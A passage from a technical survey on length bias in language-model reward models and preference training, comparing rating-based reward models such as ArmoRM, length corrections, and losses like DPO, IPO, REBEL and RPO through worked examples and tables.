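NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) most explicitly states the belief that ratings reduce length bias. It says that regression models with several attributes are better than pairwise ranking models at separating real helpfulness from irrelevant features, and gives the example of a preference for longer but unhelpful answers. NVIDIA's reward model was a regression model with one output for each of the five attributes that the HelpSteer2 annotators rated.

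The only results given with the claim are RewardBench accuracies. The model scored 92.0% overall and 87.1% in Chat-Hard, a category where the differences between answers are subtle. The competing models came from other companies and probably differed in size and training data as well as in the type of training. The results show that the model was accurate, but they do not support the claim about length, because they include no ranking model trained on comparable data and no measurement of how either kind of model responds to length.

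Ratings may still lead to less length bias than comparisons. When annotators rate verbosity separately, they can record that an answer is long without counting it as more helpful. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found weak support for this idea. In UltraFeedback, a large dataset in which GPT-4 rated answers on separate aspects such as truthfulness and helpfulness, the preferred answers averaged 198 words and the others 175, a difference of 13%. In comparisons from AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 only chooses between answers, the difference was 36%. But the two datasets use different prompts and answers from different models, so the smaller difference in UltraFeedback may have nothing to do with the ratings.

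The strongest reason for doubt is that ratings of other qualities can themselves rise with verbosity. The developers of ArmoRM ran into this problem.

### How ArmoRM computes its score

ArmoRM (absolute-rating multi-objective reward model) is the reward model that Matrenok and colleagues used in their experiment on length bias. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), a different group from the HelpSteer2 team, described it in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They designed it to keep the detail that is lost when developers convert ratings to preferences. It computes a score in three steps.

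1. **Predict the ratings.** The model reads the prompt and the answer and predicts 19 attributes, each on a scale from 0 to 1. They come from eight datasets and include the five HelpSteer attributes, five from UltraFeedback, five for computer code and one for safety. Human annotators rated the HelpSteer answers, and GPT-4 rated those in UltraFeedback. No answer has all 19 ratings, so the regression ignores the missing ones.
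2. **Subtract verbosity.** Most of the attributes correlate strongly with verbosity. The model therefore subtracts a multiple of the predicted HelpSteer verbosity rating from each one.
3. **Weight the attributes.** A small additional network, the gate, reads only the prompt and assigns each attribute a weight. The weights are never negative and sum to one. Safety can thus count for more when a prompt invites a harmful answer, and for less when it asks for help with mathematics.

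If $r_i$ is the prediction for attribute $i$, $g_i(x)$ its weight and $\lambda_i$ the multiple for the verbosity correction, the final score is

$$R(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,\big[r_i(x,y)-\lambda_i\,r_{\text{verbosity}}(x,y)\big]$$

Suppose the gate gives all the weight to helpfulness, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. A concise answer with a helpfulness of 0.70 and a verbosity of 0.40 scores 0.50. A wordier answer with a helpfulness of 0.78 and a verbosity of 0.70 scores 0.43, so the correction reverses the ranking.

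Wang and colleagues chose each $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected attribute had zero correlation with the verbosity rating on one reference dataset, UltraFeedback. They used Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the values rather than their size.

Despite its name, ArmoRM learns from comparisons as well as ratings. Its main network comes from an earlier Bradley–Terry reward model, which Wang and colleagues kept unchanged while fitting the 19 outputs. They then trained the gate with the Bradley–Terry loss on ten preference datasets. ArmoRM scored 89.0% on RewardBench, compared with 83.6% for the Bradley–Terry model it was built from. The evaluation does not show how much of this gain came from the ratings, the gate or the verbosity correction, and it does not test for length bias.

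### What zero correlation leaves open

The correction makes 19 correlations with the verbosity rating zero on one dataset. This does not guarantee that the final score is independent of length, partly because verbosity is a rating rather than a token count. A long answer with a lot of necessary content may get a low verbosity rating, so the penalty barely lowers its score.

The weighting can also reintroduce a correlation with verbosity. Even if every corrected attribute is uncorrelated with verbosity, their weighted sum can still be correlated with it, because the weights change from prompt to prompt and rank correlations are not additive. Wang and colleagues trained the gate to reproduce preferences, so if those preferences favour long answers, the gate can learn weights that favour them too.

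A further difficulty is that a correlation over a whole dataset mixes different prompts. The following scores have zero correlation with verbosity, whether one uses Spearman correlation or the ordinary kind:

| | Verbosity | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, answer A | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Prompt 1, answer B | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Prompt 2, answer A | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Prompt 2, answer B | 0.8 | 0.7 |

For both prompts, the wordier answer scores 0.2 higher. A policy trained on these scores would learn to write wordier answers, because training compares answers to the same prompt. ArmoRM could still have such a bias after its correction, but this example doesn't show that it does.

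Finally, the result applies to the answers in UltraFeedback, which came from a particular set of models. A newly trained policy writes different answers, and the correlation on those may not be zero, so Matrenok and colleagues could not assume there was no length bias on the answers in their own experiment. Zero may also be the wrong target. If the longer answers in UltraFeedback were better on average, part of the original correlation was justified, and the correction penalises some answers for useful detail.

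### Correcting length without ratings

Other researchers have tried to remove length bias from reward models trained on comparisons. The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount per character. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) tested a penalty of 0.001, so an answer with 1,000 extra characters loses one unit of reward. The effect of this penalty depends on the scale of the model's rewards. Given the gaps that *reward-lens* reports, one unit would change few of the Skywork model's rankings, but for ArmoRM it would be at least ten times the typical gap between a better and a worse answer.

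Huang and colleagues therefore proposed estimating the effect of length from the scores themselves. They assume that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length. For each answer, they fit a line to the scores of other answers with similar lengths, giving the closest lengths the most weight, and subtract the line's value from the answer's score. The correction needs no further training and takes about 30 seconds on one processor for 300,000 answers. Across 33 Bradley–Terry reward models, it improved RewardBench scores by 3.11 points on average, with the largest gains in models that had a strong length bias.

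The method works only if longer answers in the data are no better, on average, than shorter ones. Otherwise, it removes the reward for real quality along with the bias. It also pools answers to different prompts, although the Bradley–Terry loss leaves an additive constant in the reward undetermined for each prompt. If the constants are higher for prompts with long answers, the difference appears in the fitted line as length bias. *One Bias After Another* makes the related point that corrections fitted to pooled data may not work for choosing among answers to a single prompt.

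A year later, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, moved the correction into training. They first train an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, including its length bias. Then they train a small second network to predict the reward model's scores from the length of each answer alone. In the last stage, the reward model continues to learn from the preferences, with an added penalty on any correlation between its scores and the second network's predictions. They alternate between training the two networks, eight steps at a time, so that the second can learn any remaining dependence on length.

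In the fitted curves, reward rose almost linearly with length for short answers, then levelled off, and in some cases fell slightly for very long ones. A fixed penalty per character that corrects properly for length in short answers is therefore too harsh for long ones.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method with two models of 7 and 9 billion parameters and human comparisons from Anthropic. The preferred answer was the longer one in 58% of the test pairs. The corrected model became less accurate on those pairs and more accurate on the others, and its overall accuracy fell slightly. They argue that it fell because the model stopped relying on a shortcut, since always picking the longer answer would be right for 58% of the pairs. This is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if the correction had removed some justified preference for longer answers.

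Both groups also converted their corrected scores to preferences and used them to align language models with DPO, and both report better length-controlled win rates. These results show that better scores lead to better preference labels, but not whether a policy trained directly on the corrected scores would have had less length bias.

### Reward models that penalise verbosity

By 2026, some of the strongest reward models had the opposite bias. *One Bias After Another* demonstrates this with grade-school mathematics problems, where a correct solution can be short or long. For each problem, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues used a small Llama model to produce an incorrect solution, a correct one of similar length, and a wordier version of the correct one. The wordier versions averaged 477 words and the concise ones 171. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct solution to the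 incorrect one equally often, whether the correct one is concise or wordy.

None of the five reward models passed this test. An older one based on DeBERTa, a small language model, could not tell correct from incorrect solutions of normal length, but it often chose the correct solution when that one was wordy. Several newer models were more likely to prefer a concise incorrect solution to a wordy correct one, even though their developers had selected the training data to remove a preference for verbosity. If the rewriting sometimes introduced errors, part of this penalty on wordy solutions would be justified.

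The wordy solutions in this test were lengthened versions of complete solutions, whereas longer answers that a model writes naturally can contain more information. A reward model could penalise the lengthened solutions and still favour naturally longer answers, so this test alone cannot show how it treats length in general.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues correct the bias inside the reward model. They subtract the average internal representation of the concise solutions from that of the wordy ones, which gives a direction associated with verbosity. They then remove the component along this direction from every answer's representation, just before the model computes its score. This narrowed the gap for models with either bias and did not reduce their accuracy on concise solutions. Unlike a length penalty, the method doesn't require knowing in advance whether the model rewards or punishes long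 answers.

### How little biased data is enough

Correcting for length does not remove other surface biases. Zhang and colleagues gave reward models pairs of answers that differed in only one formatting feature. ArmoRM preferred the version with bold text in 98% of pairs, but the version with a list in only 50.5%, which is close to chance. FsfairX, a Bradley–Terry model of the same size, preferred bold text in 95.5% of pairs and lists in 68.5%. A version of FsfairX with additional training against several known biases preferred bold text less often, in 77.5% of pairs, but lists more often, in 84%.

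Zhang and colleagues also measured how much biased data it takes to create such a preference. They took up to 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback and removed every example that contained the feature in question. They then added a small number of pairs in which the preferred answer had the feature and the rejected answer was the same text without it, and trained a Bradley–Terry model based on Llama 3 8B.

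| Share of added pairs | Preference for bold text | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

A share of 0.70% is at most about 500 pairs. They have so much influence because the two answers in each pair differ in only one feature. The Bradley–Terry loss on such a pair can fall only if the model scores that feature higher, whereas the answers in an ordinary pair differ in many ways that could explain the preference. This fits the suggestion by Singhal and colleagues that a small set of easy examples may dominate what a reward model learns about length.

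The bias was easy to introduce in this experiment, however, because no other example contained the feature and could count against it. With length, every pair of answers that differ in length provides some evidence for or against longer answers. Zhang and colleagues did not try the same experiment with regression on ratings, so it is unknown whether a few hundred inflated ratings would have a similar effect.

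## What is lost when a reward becomes a preference label

To use a reward model's scores with DPO, a developer labels the higher-scoring of two answers as preferred. Even if the scores have little length bias, the labels can have more, depending on how the gaps between scores vary with length and on what the policy learns from the pairs.

### Gap size, near-ties and overall quality

The most obvious loss is the size of the gap: DPO treats a win by 0.7 and a win by 0.01 the same way.

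If human judges choose at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, their labels still contain some information about the gap between the two answers' rewards, because judges pick the worse answer more often when the gap is small. But large gaps are hard to tell apart. Judges pick the worse answer in 0.67% of comparisons when the gap is 5 and in 0.03% when it is 8, so distinguishing these gaps takes hundreds of comparisons or more. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note that the known error bounds for methods trained only on preferences grow exponentially with the range of the rewards. They prove bounds without this exponential growth for methods that also use the size of the gap, provided the gaps are accurate. When a program labels the higher score as the winner, the same pair always gets the same label, so repeating the comparison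 adds no information about the gap.

Near-ties cause a different problem, because small errors in the scores can decide them. Suppose each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. An answer that is truly better by 0.01 then gets the lower score about 44% of the time, while an answer that is better by 0.7 practically never does. These errors have little effect on a policy trained on score differences, since the difference in a near-tie is usually small whichever answer scores higher, but converting the scores to a preference label turns that small difference into a full win. Conversion also amplifies systematic errors. If a reward model adds 0.02 to the longer of two equally good answers and makes no other errors, the longer answer is labeled as preferred every time.

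Labels also omit whether both answers are good or both are bad. Viano and colleagues argue that a policy should imitate both answers when both are good and avoid both when both are bad. Matrenok and colleagues likewise object that training on a pair can lower the probability of one answer even when both are better than what the model usually writes.

For example, suppose a prompt has three possible answers with rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and the reference policy gives them probabilities of 10%, 10% and 80%. With $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy gives them 73%, 27% and 0.2%, so the second answer should become more likely. But if the training data contain only the first two answers, the second is labeled the loser, and DPO lowers its probability relative to the first.

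Training on the gap between rewards can still make both good answers rarer. The difference of 0.1 between the first two answers requires only that the first become 2.7 times as likely as the second. A policy that gives them probabilities of 2.7% and 1% meets this requirement exactly, although both answers are now less likely than before. Viano and colleagues propose methods that use the gap but not the individual scores, so their proposal resolves only part of their own objection.

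### Frequent small wins and rare large losses

Losing the gap can create length bias even when the scores do not favour longer answers on average. Suppose that in 80% of pairs the longer answer scores 0.1 higher, perhaps because it includes one more useful detail. In the other 20% it scores 0.4 lower, perhaps because it rambles. The average difference is

$$0.8\times 0.1-0.2\times 0.4=0$$

After conversion, the longer answer wins 80% of the labels. A Bradley–Terry model that can use only length will choose the advantage $d$ for the longer answer that reproduces this share:

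$$\sigma(d)=0.8\quad\Rightarrow\quad d=\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2}\approx 1.39$$

The average is the right standard because alignment aims to maximise average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. If a policy cannot distinguish the two kinds of pair, longer answers do not raise its average reward, so the best it can do is leave their probability unchanged. DPO would give longer answers an implicit reward 1.39 higher. With $\beta=0.1$, that multiplies the odds of the longer answer by $4^{10}$, or about a million.

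The bias comes from always labelling the higher-scoring answer as the winner. If the developer instead drew each winner at random, using the Bradley–Terry probability for the gap between the two scores, the longer answer would win 50.02% of the time, which would almost remove the bias. This remedy depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by 10 would raise the longer answer's win rate to 59%, and larger multiples would bring it close to 80% again.

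Converting scores to preference labels can also favour shorter answers. If the longer answer scores 0.1 lower in 80% of pairs and 0.9 higher in the rest, it scores 0.1 higher on average but is labelled worse in 80% of pairs. Whether labels favour length more than scores do therefore depends on how the score gaps are distributed.

### When labels add no length bias

Now suppose the reward is quality plus a small length term, $R=q+0.1\,\ell$, where $\ell$ is the answer's length in hundreds of tokens. This reward has a length bias, because 100 extra tokens make up for a loss of 0.1 in quality. An answer with 100 extra tokens wins if its quality is 0.09 lower and loses if it is 0.11 lower.

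To match the labels, a policy that can represent both quality and length must put the boundary between winning and losing in the same place as the reward does. If the data contain enough pairs near that boundary, the labels determine the ratio between the weights on quality and length, which is the same as in the reward. Converting the reward to labels then adds no length bias, but it does not remove the bias already in the reward.

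Preference labels do not determine the size of the reward's weights on quality and length. Multiplying both weights by 10 leaves every label unchanged, and when the labels never contradict each other, the logistic loss keeps falling as the weights grow. A policy trained on such labels can therefore move much further from the reference policy and have an implicit reward that rises more steeply with length, even though it trades quality against length exactly as the original reward does. So a steeper length slope after DPO does not by itself show that the labels distorted this trade-off.

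The result changes if the policy can use only length. Suppose the longer and shorter answers have the same average quality, and their quality differences are normally distributed. Answers with 100 extra tokens then have an average reward advantage of 0.1. If the quality differences have a standard deviation of 1, the longer answer wins 54% of the labels, and its Bradley–Terry advantage is 0.16. If the standard deviation is 0.1, it wins 84%, and the advantage is 1.67. The same length term therefore looks about ten times as large when the answers are close in quality, as they may often be when one model wrote both.

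### What decides between the two cases

Converting rewards to preference labels therefore creates length bias when longer answers win more often than their average advantage justifies and the policy learns to favor length instead of the qualities that produced those wins. A large language model can probably represent many of these qualities, but it may learn length first because length is easier to detect. The easy pairs that Singhal and colleagues identified and the early growth in length that Park and colleagues saw under DPO both suggest this.

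Even a policy that can detect the relevant quality may give it the wrong weight if the pairs are not varied enough. Suppose all the large losses in the 80/20 example come from padding. Extra length adds 0.1 to the score and padding subtracts 0.5, so the weight on padding should be five times the weight on length. But the policy can learn from the labels only that longer answers win without padding and lose with it, so any weight on padding larger than the weight on length fits the labels perfectly. A simple linear model trained for long enough with the logistic loss approaches a ratio of two, which gives length 2.5 times too much weight relative to padding. The score differences would determine both weights exactly.

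Labels have an advantage over score differences when a reward model ranks answers correctly but exaggerates some gaps. Labels depend only on the order of the scores, so converting the scores to labels removes the exaggeration. In the 80/20 example, the average difference is zero only because each loss is four times as large as each win. If the true loss were 0.2 instead of 0.4, longer answers would be better on average, and a policy trained on the reported differences would not learn this. The gaps also change when a method transforms the scores, as when QRPO replaces them with quantiles.

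### Losses that keep the gap

Several methods train on pairs without reducing the reward difference to a label. To compare them, let $g$ be the first answer's reward minus the second's, and let $d$ be the same difference in implicit rewards under the policy being trained. When the preferred answer comes first, DPO's loss on a pair is $-\log\sigma(d)$, which does not contain $g$.

REBEL uses the squared error between the two differences:

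$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{REBEL}}=\mathbb{E}\big[(d-g)^2\big]$$

For a single pair, this loss is smallest when $d$ equals $g$, as it does for the optimal policy. If the policy cannot tell several pairs apart, the best $d$ is their average $g$, so in the 80/20 example REBEL gives longer answers no advantage. Gao and colleagues designed REBEL to run in rounds. In each round, the current policy writes one answer to each prompt, and a second answer comes from the same policy or an existing dataset. The reward model scores both, the policy learns the difference in scores, and the new policy becomes the reference for the next round. Matrenok and colleagues used a single round with a fixed reference policy and found little length bias, although REBEL did worse than DPO on their coding test.

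*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) uses the same squared error on a fixed set of answers. The paper calls this distillation because the policy learns to reproduce the score differences of a separate reward model. The reward model can score all the answers once before training, so the rest of the procedure is nearly identical to DPO. If the data cover every possible pair of answers, the policy that minimises the loss also maximises the shared objective for that reward. This holds for any finite reward, including one that does not follow the Bradley–Terry model.

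They prefer reward differences to labels because a label sets no limit on $d$. They consider a dataset in which each answer appears in only one pair, and a policy that can adjust the probability of each answer separately. DPO's loss then approaches its minimum only as $d$ goes to infinity for every pair, which drives the probability of the losing answers to zero. The parameter $\beta$ can slow this but cannot prevent it. The winning answers only need a probability above zero, so the policy can move almost all of its probability to answers that are not in the data. A real policy may not get that far, because it shares its parameters across all answers and developers stop training early. Even so, the loss does not make it stop sooner for a near-tie than for a clear win.

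NVIDIA developed reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO) for a similar reason. Most of the preference data in the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* were synthetic, with a reward model choosing the winner, and the report describes RPO as a way to prevent overfitting in DPO. NVIDIA first trained the model with DPO and then ran three rounds of RPO, starting from the DPO model. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, generalise the loss to

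$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{D}(d\,\|\,\eta g)\,\big]$$

where $\eta$ scales the rewards and $\mathbb{D}$ measures the distance between the two differences. One choice for $\mathbb{D}$ is half the squared error, which gives the loss of REBEL and distillation when $\eta=1$. NVIDIA's original choice was a KL divergence. It converts both differences to Bradley–Terry probabilities, $\sigma(d)$ and $\sigma(\eta g)$, and compares these. With this choice, a narrow win becomes a probability slightly above one half instead of a certain win.

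Sun and colleagues show that DPO is the special case of this KL version in which $g$ is infinite for every pair. Training on preference labels with DPO therefore treats every winner as infinitely better than the loser. Another special case is Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which uses squared error but sets the target difference to ½ for every pair. This prevents $d$ from growing without limit but still ignores the size of the gap between the scores.

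Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, keep DPO's logistic loss and require a larger lead when the gap is larger. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives their loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ODPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(d-\alpha f(g)\big)\big]$$

where $f$ is any increasing function and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the offset. With $\alpha=0$, this is DPO. In a summarisation test, they set the offset from human ratings of the summaries. Averaged over several sampling temperatures, the resulting policy beat human-written summaries more often than a DPO policy did. The offset sets a lead to aim for but, unlike the target in REBEL, does not stop $d$ from growing beyond it.

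Viano and colleagues combine both kinds of signal. One of their methods, RDPO, has the same loss as DPO with an offset proportional to $g$. Another, ML-RDPO, adds DPO's loss to the squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ML-RDPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\sigma(d)+\frac{(g-d)^2}{2V}\Big]$$

Here $V$ is the assumed variance of the errors in the gaps, so a smaller value gives the gaps more weight. Across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, RDPO had the highest average win rate against the starting model, followed by ML-RDPO. Both did better than DPO, which uses only the labels, and distillation, which uses only the gaps. This agrees with what Wang and colleagues found for reward models. But when the labels are converted from the same scores, adding DPO's loss merely reintroduces part of the distortion.

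The table shows how large an advantage each loss gives to longer answers in the 80/20 example, if the policy can use only length.

| Method | Loss on one pair | Signal | Advantage of the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(d)$ | Binary | 1.39 |
| IPO | $(d-\tfrac12)^2$ | Binary | 0.30 |
| REBEL and distillation | $(d-g)^2$ | Graded | 0 |
| RPO with KL, $\eta=1$ | $\mathrm{KL}$ from $\sigma(g)$ to $\sigma(d)$ | Graded | 0.001 |
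| RPO with KL, $\eta=10$ | $\mathrm{KL}$ from $\sigma(10g)$ to $\sigma(d)$ | Graded | 0.36 |
| DPO with an offset, $f(g)=g$, $\alpha=1$ | $-\log\sigma(d-g)$ | Graded | 1.40 |
| DPO with an offset, $f(g)=\log g$, $\alpha=1$ | $-\log\sigma(d-\log g)$ | Graded | 0.15 |
| ML-RDPO, $V=1$ | $-\log\sigma(d)+\tfrac12(g-d)^2$ | Both | 0.24 |

IPO uses squared error and still favours longer answers, so squared error alone does not remove the bias. Squared error is also unnecessary, because RPO with the KL divergence has almost no bias when $\eta$ is 1. With $\eta=10$, the bias is still only 0.036 on the original reward scale, but it approaches DPO's value of 1.39 as $\eta$ increases further.

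Using the gap is not enough either. DPO with an offset equal to the gap has slightly more bias than ordinary DPO, because the many narrow wins still outnumber the few large losses and the loss function does not limit $d$. Using the logarithm of the gap works better here because it gives narrow wins a strongly negative offset, so they contribute little to the loss function. A policy that recognised rambling would do better under all of these loss functions, so these results are for an extreme case.

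### A test on length-skewed preferences

Fisch and colleagues tested distillation on preference data with different amounts of length skew. For the Reddit summarisation task, they trained an "oracle" reward model on human comparisons. They used it to relabel every pair and later to measure success. After relabelling, the longer summary won in 61% of pairs, where "longer" means having at least 10% more tokens.

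From these pairs, they selected seven training sets of 30,000 pairs each. The share of pairs in which the longer summary won ranged from 20% to 80%. Every label still agreed with the oracle, so the skew came from the selection of pairs and not from wrong labels. They compared DPO and IPO with three forms of distillation:

- **Plain distillation** trains one reward model on the skewed set and then trains the policy on its score differences.
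- **Pessimistic distillation** adds a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, to guard against errors in the reward model.
- **Ensemble distillation** also uses the penalty, but trains five reward models on subsets with different length skews. For each batch of examples, it uses the reward model that best matches the policy's current implicit reward.

All policies started from PaLM-2-XS, a small Google model, fine-tuned on human-written summaries. Every method improved on this starting policy at every level of skew. When the longer summary won in half of the pairs or fewer, all three forms of distillation achieved higher oracle reward than DPO and IPO, and the ensemble was generally best. When the longer summary won in more than 60% of pairs, plain distillation was best, and again significantly better than DPO and IPO. A version of DPO with the same penalty but no reward model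 did not do better than distillation, so the penalty alone does not explain the gains.

When short summaries won most of the training pairs, the ensemble policy mostly matched reward models trained on subsets where long summaries won. The reverse happened when long summaries won most pairs. Fisch and colleagues suggest that the ensemble helps because some of its members do not share the skew in the policy's training data.

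Distillation handled skewed data better than DPO, but the results are weak evidence about length bias. The oracle favours longer summaries, so a policy could score higher on the short-skewed sets just by writing more. The experiment also did not compare the oracle's original scores with labels made from them. All the reward models learned from the labels, which do not record the gaps between scores, so distillation had to estimate new gaps. Its advantage may come from the finite targets that a reward model provides.

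The differences were small on Anthropic's helpfulness data, which had no added length skew. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the judge, chose the plain distillation policy over the starting policy in 65.6% of cases, compared with 64.2% for the DPO policy. In a direct comparison, plain distillation and DPO each won 48.2% of cases, and the rest were ties. The ensemble beat DPO by 49.7% to 46.9%.

### How the choice of pairs adds length

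The test above created skew by deliberately selecting pairs, but common ways of building preference data create it unintentionally. Developers often sample many answers to a prompt, score them all, and pair the best with the worst. This gives clear winners but also increases the difference in length between the paired answers.

Suppose score and length are normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.3 among answers to the same prompt. If the developer pairs two answers at random, the longer one wins about 60% of the time. If the developer uses the same reward model but pairs the best and worst of 16 answers, the average difference in length between winner and loser is about three times as large, and the longer answer wins about 78% of the time. Sun and colleagues paired the highest-scoring answer with a random one, which under these assumptions would give about half the average length difference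 of pairing best with worst.

Selecting extreme pairs increases the difference in quality as well as in length, so a policy that weighs both correctly need not become more biased. But a policy that learns length first receives a stronger signal in favour of longer answers.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, observed a large length difference in such pairs. They took a model already trained with DPO and used its own implicit reward to create data for another round:

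1. The model writes 16 answers to each prompt.
2. Its implicit reward ranks them, and the highest- and lowest-ranked answers become the winner and the loser.
3. The model trains on these pairs with DPO, using its previous version as the reference policy.

In the first round, the winners were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losers. Chen and colleagues then subtracted a fixed penalty per character from the implicit reward before ranking the answers. They chose a penalty of 0.023 because, of those they tried, it brought the average length difference closest to zero. With this correction, the winners were on average 21 characters shorter than the losers.

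To test the effect, they trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on pairs made with no penalty, the chosen penalty and twice that penalty. Before this training, Zephyr's AlpacaEval win rate was 10.7% uncorrected and 12.7% length-controlled.

| Penalty per character | Average answer length | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,570 | 15.4% | 13.3% |
| 0.023 | 2,109 | 19.3% | 18.9% |
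| 0.046 | 876 | 9.1% | 14.4% |

Without the penalty, the extra round of training barely improved the length-controlled win rate. With the chosen penalty, answers were 18% shorter than without it, and both the length-controlled and ordinary win rates were higher. Doubling the penalty made the answers much shorter and lowered the ordinary win rate below the starting model's.

The original difference of 1,031 characters reflects both the selection of extreme answers and the length bias of the implicit reward, and the experiment does not separate the two. A reward model with less length bias would probably have produced a smaller difference. An average difference of zero also does not prove that the corrected pairs are unbiased, because the preferred answer could still be slightly longer in most pairs and much shorter in the rest.

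## How the training loss can itself favour longer answers

DPO and REBEL differ in both their loss functions and their training signals. The length bias that Matrenok and colleagues found with DPO might therefore come from its loss, and binary labels could be harmless with a different loss. Three properties of DPO's loss could favour longer answers: it adds up the log-ratios of all the tokens in each answer, it depends only on the difference between the two answers' totals, and it keeps falling as that difference grows in favour of the preferred answer.

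### Implicit reward as a sum over tokens

Because token probabilities multiply, an answer's implicit reward is a sum with one term per token:

$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Suppose training has raised the log-ratio of every token to 0.03 in two answers, one of 100 tokens and one of 300. This value is realistic, because Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, measured an average of 0.033 per token on a small model's answers after DPO. With $\beta=0.1$, the implicit rewards are 0.3 and 0.9. The policy has changed by the same amount per token in both answers, but the longer one has a reward 0.6 higher, which corresponds to a 65% probability of being preferred under the Bradley–Terry model.

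Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that this sum makes DPO favour length even when the labels are unbiased. The sum overstates the preferred answer's lead in reward when that answer is the longer one, and understates it when that answer is the shorter one. They argue that pairs with an overstated lead contribute more to training, so the policy learns to write long answers.

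The last step of this argument is wrong as stated. Lu and colleagues' gradient formula weights each pair by its margin, but the weight in DPO is $\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)$, which shrinks as the margin grows. In the example, the pair has a weight of 0.35 if the longer answer is preferred and 0.65 if the shorter one is, so summing the log-ratios over tokens slows the learning of a preference for length. The effect reverses when the log-ratios are negative. At −0.03 per token, the implicit rewards are −0.3 and −0.9, and the pair has the larger weight when the longer answer is preferred. DPO often lowers the probability of both answers as training goes on, so Lu and colleagues could still be right about the later stages.

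Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, reach a similar conclusion by differentiating the DPO loss with respect to each answer's probability. In magnitude, the derivative for the preferred answer is $\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)/\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ times the derivative for the rejected answer. If every token has a probability of 0.5, an answer of 300 tokens is about $10^{60}$ times less likely than one of 100, so the loss is about $10^{60}$ times more sensitive to the longer answer's probability. Liu and colleagues infer that DPO mainly makes the longer answer more likely when it is preferred and less likely when it is rejected. Making a rejected longer answer less likely does not necessarily make the shorter, preferred answer more likely.

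However, the factor of $10^{60}$ comes from measuring absolute changes in two probabilities of very different sizes. Raising the longer answer's probability by 1% of its value changes the loss as much as lowering the shorter answer's by 1%.

Longer answers add more terms to each training step. Raising every token's log-ratio by the same amount widens the margin in pairs where the winner is longer and narrows it where the winner is shorter. At the start of training, when all pairs have the same weight, these effects cancel if winners and losers have the same average length. Summing log-ratios over tokens can therefore amplify a length difference in the data, but this calculation gives no reason to expect a length preference from balanced data.

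A higher implicit reward for long answers also does not by itself make a policy write longer ones. Answer length depends on when the policy produces the end-of-sequence token, and the log-ratios of other tokens can rise without changing that.

Lu and colleagues tested their explanation on two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. The preferred answer was always longer in one set and always shorter in the other. They trained a 13-billion-parameter TÜLU 2 model on each set with DPO and averaged its accuracy over five benchmarks. The average was 49.7% before DPO, 51.0% after training on the set with longer preferred answers and 40.6% after training on the set with shorter ones. The model trained on shorter preferred answers scored only 6% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

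They attribute the collapse to underestimated rewards for short winning answers. But the shorter answer always wins in that set, so any method that learns from the labels could train the model to write shorter answers. The result therefore does not separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the data.

Lu and colleagues also found that DPO does not always lengthen answers. On the full UltraFeedback data, it raised the average answer length of the TÜLU 2 model from 262 tokens to 372, but barely changed that of Llama 3 8B Instruct, which went from 421 to 422. They suggest that Llama 3's answer length was stable because its developers had already trained it with RLHF and DPO.

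### A margin without a limit

DPO sets no limit on the margin $d$ between the winner's and the loser's implicit rewards, whereas a squared loss sets a target. The slope of DPO's loss shrinks from −0.5 at a margin of 0 to −0.12 at 2 and −0.007 at 5, but never reaches zero.

Length matters here because small changes per token can add up to a wide margin. Suppose the winner is 200 tokens longer than the loser, and the policy can only shift every token's log-ratio by the same amount. With $\beta=0.1$, a margin of ½ requires a shift of 0.025 per token, and a margin of 5 requires 0.25. A larger shift always lowers the DPO loss, but a shift beyond 0.025 raises the IPO loss, because IPO's target margin is ½.

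IPO trains on the same binary labels as DPO but uses a squared loss like REBEL, so comparing the three methods could help separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the training signal. Researchers could train all three on the same pairs and tune them to end equally far from the reference policy. If DPO's length bias comes from the unlimited margin, IPO should have as little length bias as REBEL. If it comes from discarding the size of the reward gap, IPO should have more length bias than REBEL.

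In the earlier 80/20 example, IPO gives longer answers a smaller advantage than DPO does, but that advantage is still 60% of the margin IPO gives an answer that always wins. A squared loss therefore limits the effect of misleading labels on the policy but does not correct the labels.

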